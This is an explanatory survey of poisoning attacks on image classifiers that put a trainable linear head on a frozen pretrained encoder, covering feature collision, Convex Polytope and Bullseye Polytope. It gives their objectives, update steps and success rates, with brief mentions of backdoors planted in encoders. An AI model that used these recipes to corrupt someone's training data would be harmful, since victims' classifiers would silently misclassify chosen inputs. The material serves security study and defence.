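# Feature-space poisoning of models built on a frozen encoder

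## Frozen encoders, linear heads and poisoned training data

Feature-space poisoning is a way of damaging a machine-learning classifier through its training data. It applies to classifiers with two parts: a large pretrained network that converts each input into a list of numbers, and a small trainable layer that converts the list into a prediction. The attacker works out which lists of numbers would spoil the small layer, then looks for realistic inputs that produce them. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the central experiments on image classifiers in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, and the example here uses their setup.

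### From a photograph to a prediction

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a photograph of a dog is a list of 3,072 numbers. Raw pixels are a poor basis for classification because shifting the dog slightly changes most of them. An encoder, written f, is a pretrained network that maps the pixels to a different list of numbers, called the feature vector. Pictures of similar things tend to have feature vectors that are close together. One of the encoders in Lu and colleagues' experiments is a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network whose feature vectors have 512 numbers.

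The linear head turns the feature vector into class scores. It holds 512 weights for each of the ten classes. To score a class, it multiplies each of that class's weights by the matching entry of the feature vector and sums the products, usually adding a constant. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The symbol ω stands for all the head's weights, 5,120 here, excluding the constants. Training adjusts ω to lower a loss l, which grows as the head assigns less probability to the correct labels. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training does not change its weights, of which a ResNet-18 has about eleven million.

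Every attack in this field depends on the fact that, when the encoder is frozen, a training image x affects the head only through its feature vector f(x) and its label. Two images with the same feature vector and label therefore have the same effect on ω, however different they look. Feature collision, an early attack, exploits this by altering an image until its features match those of another image.

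### How contrastive pretraining produces an encoder

Most of these encoders come from self-supervised training, which needs no labels, because images are much easier to collect than to label. Lu and colleagues used contrastive pretraining. Their ResNet-18 was pretrained with SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

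SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The two copies of the dog form a positive pair. The other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder maps every copy to a feature vector h, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps h to a second vector z. For a positive pair i and j the loss is

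ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss falls when the two dog copies land close together and far from the copies of everything else. After training, one throws the projection head away and keeps f.

The choice of alterations matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that crops of the same picture tend to share a colour distribution, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about dogs. Distorting the colours prevents this. With a linear classifier on top of the frozen network, their best model reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels throughout.

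### Why practitioners freeze the encoder

Encoders have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of encoders from Meta. The largest has seven billion parameters and was trained with a different self-supervised method, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing average of itself. A logistic regression (a linear head whose scores become probabilities) fitted on top of this frozen encoder classifies 99.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Training the encoder further would therefore add little on a task like this.

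For people outside machine learning, the bigger attraction is probably needing fewer labels. In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) sorted marine photographs into 20 categories. They fitted a logistic regression on 768-number feature vectors from an 86-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder not adapted to underwater images, and the whole procedure runs on ordinary hardware. With 13 labelled images per category, the macro F1 was 81.8%. (Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score and averages it over categories, so each category counts equally.) With all 6,559 training labels, the score was 91.5%, compared with a published 88.9% for a network that other researchers had trained end to end on the same benchmark.

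Freezing also saves computation, since the encoder needs to process each image only once. *CanViT* (2026) trained linear heads for five DINOv3 encoders on stored feature vectors, without running the encoders or loading the images again. In deployment, one pass through the encoder can feed several heads, and Meta's announcement of the model, *DINOv3* (2025), stresses this advantage for small devices. Meta says the World Resources Institute uses DINOv3 to detect tree loss in satellite images, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses the previous version, DINOv2, for several vision tasks on exploration robots.

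A linear head cannot recover information that the frozen encoder has discarded. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) documents such a loss in X-rays, again with logistic regression as the head. Frozen encoders with linear heads are therefore in current use well beyond benchmark images, including in settings where a wrong prediction matters.

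### Kinds of poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a model learns. The taxonomy that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes sorts the attacks by what the attacker is after:

- A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen test examples. The attacker might want one particular dog photograph to come out as "cat" and leave everything else alone.
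- An indiscriminate attack, which NIST files under "availability poisoning", lowers accuracy on test data as a whole. An early case concerned spam filters: attackers sent spam full of words from legitimate mail, until the filters began to block legitimate mail too.
- A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of the picture.

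Lu and colleagues study indiscriminate attacks, which are the hardest of the three to hide afterwards because, as NIST points out, the damage appears in the ordinary performance figures. But a victim who has only ever trained on the poisoned collection has no clean accuracy to compare with, and may attribute a five-point drop to the difficulty of the task.

In the simplest kind of poisoning, the attacker mislabels examples, for instance by submitting pictures of dogs labelled "cat". A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human. NIST considers clean-label poisoning the realistic case wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, as when attackers submit files to a malware database and antivirus software labels them. Lu and colleagues make each poison by altering a clean training picture, called the base image, and keeping its label. An altered picture of a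 dog is therefore still labelled "dog", and that label is clean as long as the picture still looks like a dog.

The poisoning fraction, ε_d, measures the size of an attack. It is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 50,000 clean images, a fraction of 0.03 means 1,500 added images, and a fraction of 1 means 50,000, which makes half of the training set poison. (Lu and colleagues also write ε_d = ∞ when the attacker may alter every training image, so that no clean ones remain.) The same fraction requires far fewer poisons when there are few labeled examples. Thirteen images in each of 20 categories make 260 training images, and 3% of 260 is about eight. The CIFAR-10 experiments do not establish whether eight well-made poisons would do comparable harm there.

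### What the attacker knows and can do

In Lu and colleagues' threat model, the encoder was trained properly and nobody has tampered with it since. The attacker knows the encoder's weights, the victim's clean training data and how the victim will train the head. The attacker can add labelled examples to the head's training set, either by submitting them to whoever collects the data or by posting them online for a scraper to pick up, but cannot remove or edit the clean examples.

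An attacker can easily know the encoder when the victim has downloaded a public one, which is the normal way to get one. Lu and colleagues downloaded public encoders for half of their experiments. Knowing the victim's exact training images is a stronger assumption, plausible mainly when those images are also public.

Poisoning the head's training data differs from planting a backdoor in the encoder itself. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), the attacker poisons at most about 0.5% of the pretraining images. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) hides a dormant backdoor in a released encoder, and the backdoor becomes active once the victim trains the whole network further on clean data. In both cases the encoder is corrupted, and the victim's own labelled data can be clean. Checking where the encoder came from might therefore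 help against these attacks, but it does nothing against poisons aimed at the head.

Lu and colleagues test two settings. In the same-data setting, the encoder pretrains on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and the head then trains on the same images with labels. (They call this fine-tuning, a term that more often means also updating the encoder.) After 800 passes of SimCLR and 100 passes of head training, the clean classifier labels 89.71% of test images correctly. In the transfer setting, the encoder is pretrained on ImageNet and the head trains on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy is 93.03%.

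The two settings differ in more than the source of the pretraining images. The transfer setting uses a larger encoder, a ResNet-50, trained with a different contrastive method, MoCo V3. This encoder takes images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and produces feature vectors of 2,048 numbers. Any of these differences could help explain why an attack does better in one setting than in the other.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

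Write μ for the clean training data, ν for the poisons, and f(μ) and f(ν) for their feature vectors. The victim pools the two sets and trains the head on the mixture:

ω* = the ω that minimises l(f(μ) + f(ν); ω)

The plus sign here means putting the two sets together. The attacker holds a second set of clean images, μ̃, drawn from the same source as the training data, and uses it to estimate the damage:

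choose ν in Γ to maximise l(f(μ̃); ω*)

Γ is the set of poisons the attacker allows, for example images that keep their pixel values in the normal range and still resemble their base images. The second problem contains the first, since every candidate set of poisons leads to its own ω*. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by publishing poisons, and the victim replies by training.

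A poison affects the attacker's loss, l(f(μ̃); ω), only by changing ω, the head that training produces. The attacker measures this loss on μ̃, and the poisons do not appear in the expression. If ω is held fixed, changing a poison's pixels leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient with respect to those pixels is zero. The attacker therefore cannot hold ω fixed and use gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Gradient ascent does work for fooling a finished classifier with an altered picture, because there the attacker measures the loss on the altered picture itself.

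One remedy is to differentiate through the training itself. Call the attacker's loss l₁ and the victim's training loss l₂. At the trained head the gradient of l₂ with respect to ω is zero, and it has to remain zero when the poisons shift a little. That condition determines how far ω* moves in response, and the chain rule then gives the total derivative

D_ν l₁ = −∇_ων l₂ · (∇_ωω l₂)⁻¹ · ∇_ω l₁

From right to left, the first factor is the direction in which changing the head would hurt test performance. The second is the inverse curvature of the training loss, which measures how easily the head moves in that direction. This inverse exists if the victim adds a little regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The third is the influence of each poison pixel on the training gradient. A frozen encoder makes the second factor feasible to compute. In the ResNet-18 example it is a 5,120 by 5,120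 matrix, whereas the matrix for all the network's weights would have more than a hundred trillion entries.

Even so, the attacker's problem is much harder than the victim's. With the encoder fixed and the usual cross-entropy loss, the victim's problem is convex, so any local minimum is global and ordinary training finds it. The attacker's pixels pass through every nonlinear layer of f before reaching the head, so ascent can stall at poor solutions, and requiring ν to stay inside Γ narrows the search further. Gradient Canceling, the other main approach, avoids repeated retraining by fixing a badly performing head in advance and choosing poisons that make the training gradient vanish at that head.

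Feature-targeted attacks split the task in two. Since the poisons matter to the head only through f(ν), the attacker can first treat the poisoned feature vectors as free quantities, written ζ, and choose them for the harm they do. The encoder drops out of that first step, which leaves 1,500 vectors of 512 numbers to choose at a poisoning fraction of 0.03. The second step is to find images that produce them. With μ′ for the base images, one way to do it is to minimise

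½‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖²

The first term pulls the features of the poisons towards the chosen ones, and the second keeps the pictures near their base images. A smaller closeness weight β allows larger changes to the pictures. The feature vector that the attacker picks in the first step may not match any picture of a dog, or any picture at all.

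## Feature collision: an image altered to share another image's features

An attacker can copy a feature vector from an existing photograph to be sure that some image has it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their method, feature collision, is a targeted attack.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base image b, and leaves the result, the poison p, where someone will collect it. Whoever labels p sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". The victim trains the head on the clean data plus p, and the head then classifies t as a dog.

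The attacker never alters the fish photograph, so the attack is useful when the attacker can't control what the finished model will see. The University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a plain-language page by the same researchers, gives face recognition as an example. Guards at a gate can make a visitor remove a hat or glasses designed to fool the camera, but they can do little about an employee who sent the company a poisoned photograph months earlier, when it was collecting training pictures.

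The attacker needs the encoder's weights and the target picture, but not the victim's training data, which Lu and colleagues' attacker does know. The encoder has to be the right one, because two pictures that collide in one encoder may lie far apart in another. (Polytope attacks, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, reduce this dependence by surrounding the target with several poisons.)

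### The objective and the algorithm

The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Apart from a factor of a half, this is the feature-matching formula with the fish's feature vector, f(t), as the chosen vector ζ. The first term is zero when the two feature vectors are equal, and the second is zero when x is the original dog picture. If β is zero, the fish photograph itself is a perfect solution, but a human would label it "fish" and the attack would fail. If β is very large, the solution is the unaltered dog picture, which does no harm. The attacker needs a value in between, so that the picture still looks like the dog but the encoder's output is close to its output for the fish.

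Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) had already provided good evidence, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, that an image close to b can have the features of t. They altered photographs so that a network's internal features matched those of an unrelated photograph, changing no colour value by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. In a test on 100 random pairs from ImageNet, the network classified 95% of the altered photographs as the class of the photograph they imitated, and none as their original class. Sabour and colleagues used these images to fool a trained network, whereas Shafahi and colleagues put such images into the training data.

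Their algorithm starts from the base image and alternates two steps. The first ignores the base image and moves the pixels towards the target's features:

x̂ = x − λ ∇ₓ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

Here λ is the step size. Backpropagation through the frozen encoder supplies the gradient, which gives, for every colour value in the picture, the direction of change that would bring the features closer to the fish's. The second step pulls the picture back towards the dog:

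x_new = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

This is a weighted average of x̂ and the base image. If λβ is 0.01, the new image is about 99% x̂ and 1% the original dog image. This split is convenient because only the feature term requires a pass through the network, and the pixel term has an exact solution that takes only simple arithmetic.

The picture stops changing when the two steps cancel, which happens when ∇ₓ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² = β(b − x). At that point the push towards the fish's features and the pull towards the dog's pixels are equal and opposite. (Strictly, this condition belongs to the objective with β/2 in place of β, which only changes the scale on which one sets β.)

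For large photographs, Shafahi and colleagues ran at most 1,000 rounds. They stopped sooner if the poison's feature vector came within a distance of 3 of the target's, the smallest distance between the feature vectors of any two training images. They also made β smaller for larger base images because the pixel term sums over more values.

### Why the head misclassifies an unaltered picture

A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism, with each photograph drawn as a point. The dogs form a round cluster of radius one centred on (2, 0), and most of the fish form another of the same size centred on (−2, 0). The clean head separates them with a vertical line through the origin. The target is an unusual fish at (−1, 2), well above the other fish but still on their side of the line.

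The attacker then adds the poison, labeled "dog", which the collision has placed very close to the target, say at (−0.9, 2). The vertical line classifies it as a fish, so training tilts the line. The new rule might be "dog if the horizontal coordinate plus 0.6 times the vertical one is positive". The poison then scores −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3, so the head classifies it as a dog, matching its label. The target scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the head classifies it as a dog too. The line has turned by about 31 degrees, and the target is the only clean picture whose classification changes.

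Training does not counteract the tilt, because the target is a test picture and the victim's data contain no example labelled "fish" at that spot. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes the same movement with several poisoned frogs around a target aeroplane, to motivate a filter that examines each training picture's neighbours in feature space.

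The argument also works in any number of dimensions. With two classes, the head amounts to one weight vector w and a constant c, and it answers "dog" when s(h) = w·h + c is positive for the feature vector h. Two nearby feature vectors cannot have very different scores:

s(f(t)) ≥ s(f(p)) − ‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

The head therefore classifies the target as "dog" whenever the poison's score exceeds the length of w times the distance between the two feature vectors. To guarantee success, the attacker needs the head to classify the poison as "dog" by a wide margin and the two feature vectors to stay close after training.

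In the drawing, the tilt is harmless to clean pictures because they vary little in the vertical direction. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they offer many more such directions. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a limiting case: if the clean data do not extend at all in the poison's direction, the poisoned linear model behaves exactly like the clean one on clean data. The proof supports the idea that a tilt can be harmless, but their backdoor attack uses one very long poison vector and a patch added to test inputs, so it does not show that a realistic photograph can cause such a tilt.

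### One poisoned photograph against InceptionV3

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet that represents each image as a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. Without poisoned training images, the classifier labeled 99.5% of the test images correctly.

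They then attacked all 1,099 test pictures, 698 dogs and 401 fish, one at a time. For each target they made one poison, added it to the 1,800 clean training pictures, and trained a new head from random starting weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the poisoned heads gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Overall test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst, which a victim would be unlikely to notice.

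The weight vectors of the clean and poisoned heads differed by an average of 23 degrees, which fits the explanation. Most of this rotation happened during the first pass through the training data, so the attack probably does not depend much on how long the victim trains. The success rate stayed at 100% when Shafahi and colleagues replaced the pixel penalty with a hard limit of 2 out of 255 on each colour value. It was also 100% for 100 random targets after they added cats as a third class.

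They compare their 100% with the 57% that Koh and Liang (2017) reported in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* for the same network and the same two classes. Koh and Liang differentiate through the training of the head, much as in the total derivative for the nested problem, to find how changing a training picture would raise the loss on the target. By altering one existing training picture for each target, Koh and Liang flipped the predictions for 335 of the 591 test pictures that the clean classifier had labeled correctly.

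The two figures are not quite comparable. Koh and Liang allowed only changes that disappear when the altered picture is rounded to 8-bit colour values, which is a tighter limit than 2 out of 255. Feature collision may still be the stronger method, but some of the gap probably comes from its looser limit. Koh and Liang's success rate rose to 77% with two altered pictures, and with ten they flipped all but one of the 591. They also measured how much the encoder magnifies small changes. In pixel space, their alterations moved a picture by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training picture and the centre of its class. In feature space, the same alterations moved it by about the full corresponding distance.

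Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Their head had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples. Fitting those examples means solving 1,801 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which is normally possible whatever the labels are. The head could therefore fit the poison without misclassifying any clean picture, and the training loss did fall almost to zero. With far more examples than weights, a head might misclassify the poisoned dog image, and the target would then be safe.

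### What changes when every layer trains

The same researchers also attacked a network with no frozen layers, a scaled-down AlexNet (an older convolutional design) already trained on CIFAR-10. The victim retrained it for ten passes on the same data plus the poison. The target image showed an aeroplane and the base image showed a frog.

A single poison image failed, although the collision itself had worked. Before retraining, the poisoned frog and the target aeroplane overlapped in feature space. After retraining, the poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the aeroplanes, and the final decision boundary had hardly rotated.

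Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the early layers. The poison differs from an ordinary frog only by a faint pattern of pixels, which the early filters magnify into aeroplane-like features. Training on the poison with the label "frog" adjusts those filters until the pattern no longer has that effect. Adversarial training, a standard defence, works similarly. The defender trains the network on slightly altered pictures with their correct labels, and it learns to ignore the alterations.

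This correction cannot happen with a frozen encoder. Both f(p) and f(t) are fixed before the victim starts training, so the small distance between them cannot change. The head could separate the two only by putting a very large weight on their slight difference, and training does not favor such a weight because the target is not in the training data. Training instead fits the poison by rotating the head's decision boundary, which also puts the target on the poison's side.

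To attack a network with all its layers being trained, Shafahi and colleagues had to make the poisons harder to separate from the target. Before optimising, they blended a faint copy of the target t into each base image b, replacing b with γt + (1 − γ)b, where γ was usually 0.3. They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To keep the target in its own class, the network would have to learn features that distinguished it from all the poisons at once. It often failed, and the target's features moved into the base class along with the poisons while the decision boundary stayed where it was.

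With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% on random targets and 70% on the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with least confidence. In a worked example on one aeroplane, the attack failed if the blending or the optimisation was left out, or if all the poisons came from a single base image.

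Blending makes it harder to claim that the labels are clean. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in a CIFAR-10 image, though they admit that some of their frogs look odd. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the attack and showed a cat image that it had made unrecognisable.

### Retests under common conditions

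Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose group includes one of the original authors, compared several poisoning attacks under common rules. For their main tests they chose targets and base images at random and allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 out of 255. They pretrained the frozen encoder, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes, and trained the head on CIFAR-10. Their results for feature collision on CIFAR-10 include the following:

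| What the victim trains | Training images | Poisons | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head on a frozen ResNet-18 | 2,500 | 25 | 22% |
| Head on a frozen ResNet-18 | 2,500 | 100 | 59% |
| Head on a frozen ResNet-18 | 2,500 | 250 | 93% |
| Head on a frozen ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 500 | 18% |
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 50,000 | 500 | 0% |
| All layers of a pretrained small AlexNet | 50,000 | 50, blended | 92% |
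| All layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 50, blended | 4% |

The blended attacks used the original pixel penalty instead of the hard limit.

The ratio of weights to examples does not explain the large drop from 100% to 22%. This head has 5,120 weights, about twice the number of images in the smaller training set and about a tenth of the number in the larger one. Yet the success rates are 22% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance.

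A likelier cause is that the altered images match the target's features less closely. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 colour values to adjust, compared with hundreds of thousands in a typical ImageNet photograph, and the hard limit restricts how far each value can change. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) supports this explanation. It restored the original pixel penalty, again with a frozen encoder and 1% of 50,000 images poisoned, and 40% of attacks succeeded. That figure is rough because it comes from only 20 attempts.

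Adding poisons while the training set stays the same size makes the attack much more effective. However, the 93% in the table is less alarming than it looks because the smaller training set has 250 pictures per class, so 250 poisons are equivalent to altering every picture in the base class.

The two ResNet-18 tests with 500 poisons and 50,000 images give the clearest comparison between a frozen and a trainable encoder. The attack succeeded 18% of the time with the encoder frozen and never when the whole network was trained from random weights. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) also reports a 0% success rate for feature collision against networks trained from scratch, at every number of poisons tested. Training from scratch is an extreme case, however, because the attacker has no finished encoder in which to make the images' features collide.

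Retraining a pretrained network is the fairer comparison with freezing it, and the evidence there is mixed. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time against the small AlexNet, well above the 60% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported, though the victim retrained for 20 passes in this version and other settings also differed. The same recipe almost always failed against a ResNet-18. Retraining the encoder therefore does not always correct the poison, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the network. Huang and colleagues found, as in the original experiments, that the attack on a retrained network fails unless the target is blended into the poison, which is unnecessary when the encoder is frozen.

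Even the 92% success rate depends on the attacker having the exact target picture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target left to right before testing, success against the AlexNet fell to 7%. They did not report the same test for a frozen encoder, but there too a new photograph of the same object would have somewhat different features, and the poisons would also have to be close enough to those features.

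Success also varies widely between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained clean heads on a frozen ResNet-18 a hundred times and ranked test pictures by how confidently the heads gave the right answer during training. They then used feature collision to attack pictures from both ends of the ranking, poisoning 1% of the data. The attack succeeded in 28.4% of attempts on the lowest-ranked pictures and 1.2% on the highest-ranked, although the clean heads classified all of these pictures correctly by the end of training. An average over random targets, like the 22% in the table, therefore overstates the danger to a typical well-classified picture and understates it for an unusual one. An attacker who can choose among several targets would naturally pick the unusual one.

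## Attacks on an encoder the attacker does not have

Feature collision, as Shafahi and colleagues tested it, requires access to the victim's encoder. A company denies the attacker this access if it trains its encoder privately and, to a lesser degree, if it uses a public encoder without saying which. The attacker can still make poisons on a similar encoder and hope that they work on the victim's.

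### Why a collision rarely carries over

The attacker has an encoder f, and the victim uses a different encoder g. A collision in f relies on a faint pattern of pixels that the filters in f amplify. The filters in g are different and may hardly respond to the pattern. If so, g(p) stays close to the features of other dog images, and the poison p does no harm because it acts as another correctly labelled dog image.

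An exact collision under f can fail under g only if the two encoders respond to different properties of the input. If g only multiplied f's feature vectors by a fixed matrix, for example to rotate or stretch them, equal vectors would remain equal and the collision would survive.

A rotation spoils an attack that adds a chosen vector directly to the features. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) for two networks that give identical outputs but whose feature vectors differ by a random rotation. They take the small change to the features that does the most harm in the first network and apply it in the second. The share of the harm that remains averages zero, with a variance of one divided by the number of features. With 512 features, the share is typically about 4% in size, and half the time it is negative, meaning the change helps the second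 network.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Pixel changes designed to fool some of the networks also fooled others, but changes to internal features seldom did. These attacks target a classifier that is already trained, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning, but they suggest that a feature-targeted attacker has to choose new vectors ζ for each encoder.

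Feature collisions carry over to other networks less easily than altered images that fool a classifier. Such an image only has to cross a decision boundary, whereas a colliding poison has to match the target on hundreds or thousands of feature values. Zhu and colleagues give this as a main weakness of feature collision in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. Forcing a collision in several encoders at once adds more values to match, and the optimisation then tends to make the target visible in the poison. In one of their examples, where the target is a fish and the base images show hooks, a fish's tail is visible in one poison and almost a whole fish in another.

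Defenders who use their own encoder to look for poisons face a similar uncertainty. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training sets that pair images with text. With a ResNet-50 version of the CLIP encoder, the filter caught every poison from one backdoor attack, but with a transformer version it caught only 1% of them. For another attack, switching from the ResNet-50 to the transformer raised the share caught from zero to 99.58%. But for three further attacks, the filter caught all the poisons with each of four encoder pairs.

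### Surrounding the target with several poisons

Zhu and colleagues' attack, Convex Polytope, drops the requirement that each poison match the target. It uses several poisons and tries to place the target's feature vector among theirs. The attack rests on a proposition about linear heads, which says that the following two statements are equivalent:

- Every linear head that labels all the poisons p₁, …, p_k "dog" also labels the target t "dog".
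- The target's feature vector is a convex combination of the poisons' feature vectors, which means f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), where no coefficient c_j is negative and the coefficients sum to one.

The convex combinations of two points form the line segment between them. For three points they form a filled triangle, and for more points, in general, a polytope, which gives the attack its name.

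It is easy to prove that the second statement implies the first. A head labels a feature vector h "dog" when the score for "dog" exceeds the score for every other class i, that is, when

d_i(h) = (w_dog − w_i)·h + (b_dog − b_i) > 0

for each i, where w and b are the weights and constants of the classes. Put the convex combination in place of h. Because the coefficients sum to one, the constants come out right, and

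d_i(f(t)) = c₁d_i(f(p₁)) + … + c_k d_i(f(p_k)).

If the head labels every poison "dog", all the d_i on the right are positive. Their weighted average is therefore positive, so the head labels the target "dog" as well. But if the target lies outside the polytope, some flat boundary separates it from the poisons, and a head with that boundary labels the poisons "dog" but not the target.

In the drawing used earlier for feature collision, dogs lie around (2, 0), fish around (−2, 0) and the target fish at (−1, 2). Collision needed a poison at about (−0.9, 2), almost on top of the target. Convex Polytope could use two poisons at (−2, 3) and (0, 1), each about 1.4 away, because the target is exactly halfway between them. Suppose training produces the rule "dog if the horizontal coordinate plus 0.6 times the vertical one plus 0.5 is positive", which classifies both clusters correctly. The poisons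 score 0.3 and 1.1, so the target scores their average, 0.7, and is classified as a dog. If another encoder placed the target only a quarter of the way from the first poison to the second, it would score 0.5 and still be classified as a dog. A third poison off the line would turn the segment into a triangle and leave more room for error.

The guarantee holds only if the head labels all the poisons as the attacker intends, and some heads don't. It also requires the target to lie inside the poisons' polytope, which is unlikely because real feature spaces have far more dimensions than the attacker has poisons. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, so in a 512-dimensional space the target will almost never lie exactly inside their polytope once the encoder changes. The attacker has to rely on the target landing near the polytope, which is enough if the head classifies the poisons by a wide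 margin. The real advantage over feature collision is that there are more places near a polytope than near a single point.

### Substitute encoders

To find poisons that surround the target in an encoder they cannot see, Zhu and colleagues train substitute encoders and make the poisons work in all of them. With m substitutes f₁, …, f_m, they choose the poisons and the coefficients to minimise

½ Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

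while limiting how far each colour value may move from the base image. Dividing by the squared length of the target's feature vector keeps an encoder with large outputs from dominating the sum. The coefficients can differ between substitutes, so the target may occupy a different position among the poisons in each one. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the pixels.

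Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks, three from each of six designs. While making the poisons, they also applied dropout, which switches off a random selection of each network's units at every step. Each substitute then behaves like many slightly different networks without using more memory.

Zhu and colleagues tested the poisons on eight victim encoders. Six had the same designs as the substitutes but different weights, and two had designs the attacker had not used. All eight had been pretrained on 48,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. The victim froze the encoder and trained a head on 500 other images, five of which were poisoned pictures of ships. The attacker wanted the head to label a particular frog "ship", and the researchers repeated the attack for 50 frogs. Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more against most of the victims. Feature collision, using the same substitutes,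 never exceeded a 50% success rate.

These conditions favoured the attacker in two ways. Each colour value could change by 10% of its range, about 25 out of 255, which leaves visible noise. The attacker also knew which images the victim's encoder had been pretrained on. When *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack with substitutes trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, the success rate fell to 20–25%. An attacker would often know the pretraining data of a public encoder, but rarely that of a private one.

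### Aiming for the centre

Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that Convex Polytope stops improving too early. As soon as the target is inside the polytope, the objective is zero, and nothing moves the target further in. It tends to end up close to the edge, where a small difference between encoders can put it outside. Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every coefficient at 1/k. The poisons then have to satisfy

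f_i(t) ≈ (1/k) Σ_j f_i(p_j)

in each substitute, which puts the target at their average.

Fixing the coefficients also removes the slowest part of the computation. For ten poisons and 800 rounds of optimisation, Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took 7. Bullseye Polytope also had a higher success rate, 57.75% against 51.25%, averaged over the same eight frozen victims. In a longer comparison with five poisons, a version of Bullseye Polytope that averages each poison's features over three dropout draws had a success rate 7.44 percentage points higher on average than Convex Polytope's.

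To check that centring was responsible for the gain, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed coefficients. Success generally rose as the coefficients became more equal, especially against network designs not among the substitutes. So the gain doesn't come only from fixing the coefficients.

More poisons also helped. After the same 800 rounds, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons and 42.5% with five. Larger pixel changes helped only up to a point. A limit of 3% of the colour range, close to 8 out of 255, gave 33% success, and raising the limit from 5% to 10% added about two percentage points. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attack usually fails when the victim's training set contains clean pictures of the target's own class very close to the target. Extra poisons can outnumber those pictures, but larger pixel changes do little to counter their effect.

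Both attacks need a change when the victim retrains the whole network, because training then changes the feature space. Convex Polytope succeeded less than 5% of the time in this setting when it surrounded the target only in the last layer's features. Zhu and colleagues therefore surrounded the target in several layers at once, which raised success above 60% for victims that shared an architecture with the substitutes. Bullseye Polytope beat this multi-layer version by 18.25 percentage points, or 26.75 with the three dropout draws, a larger lead than it had with a frozen encoder. Both attacks failed against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from the others.

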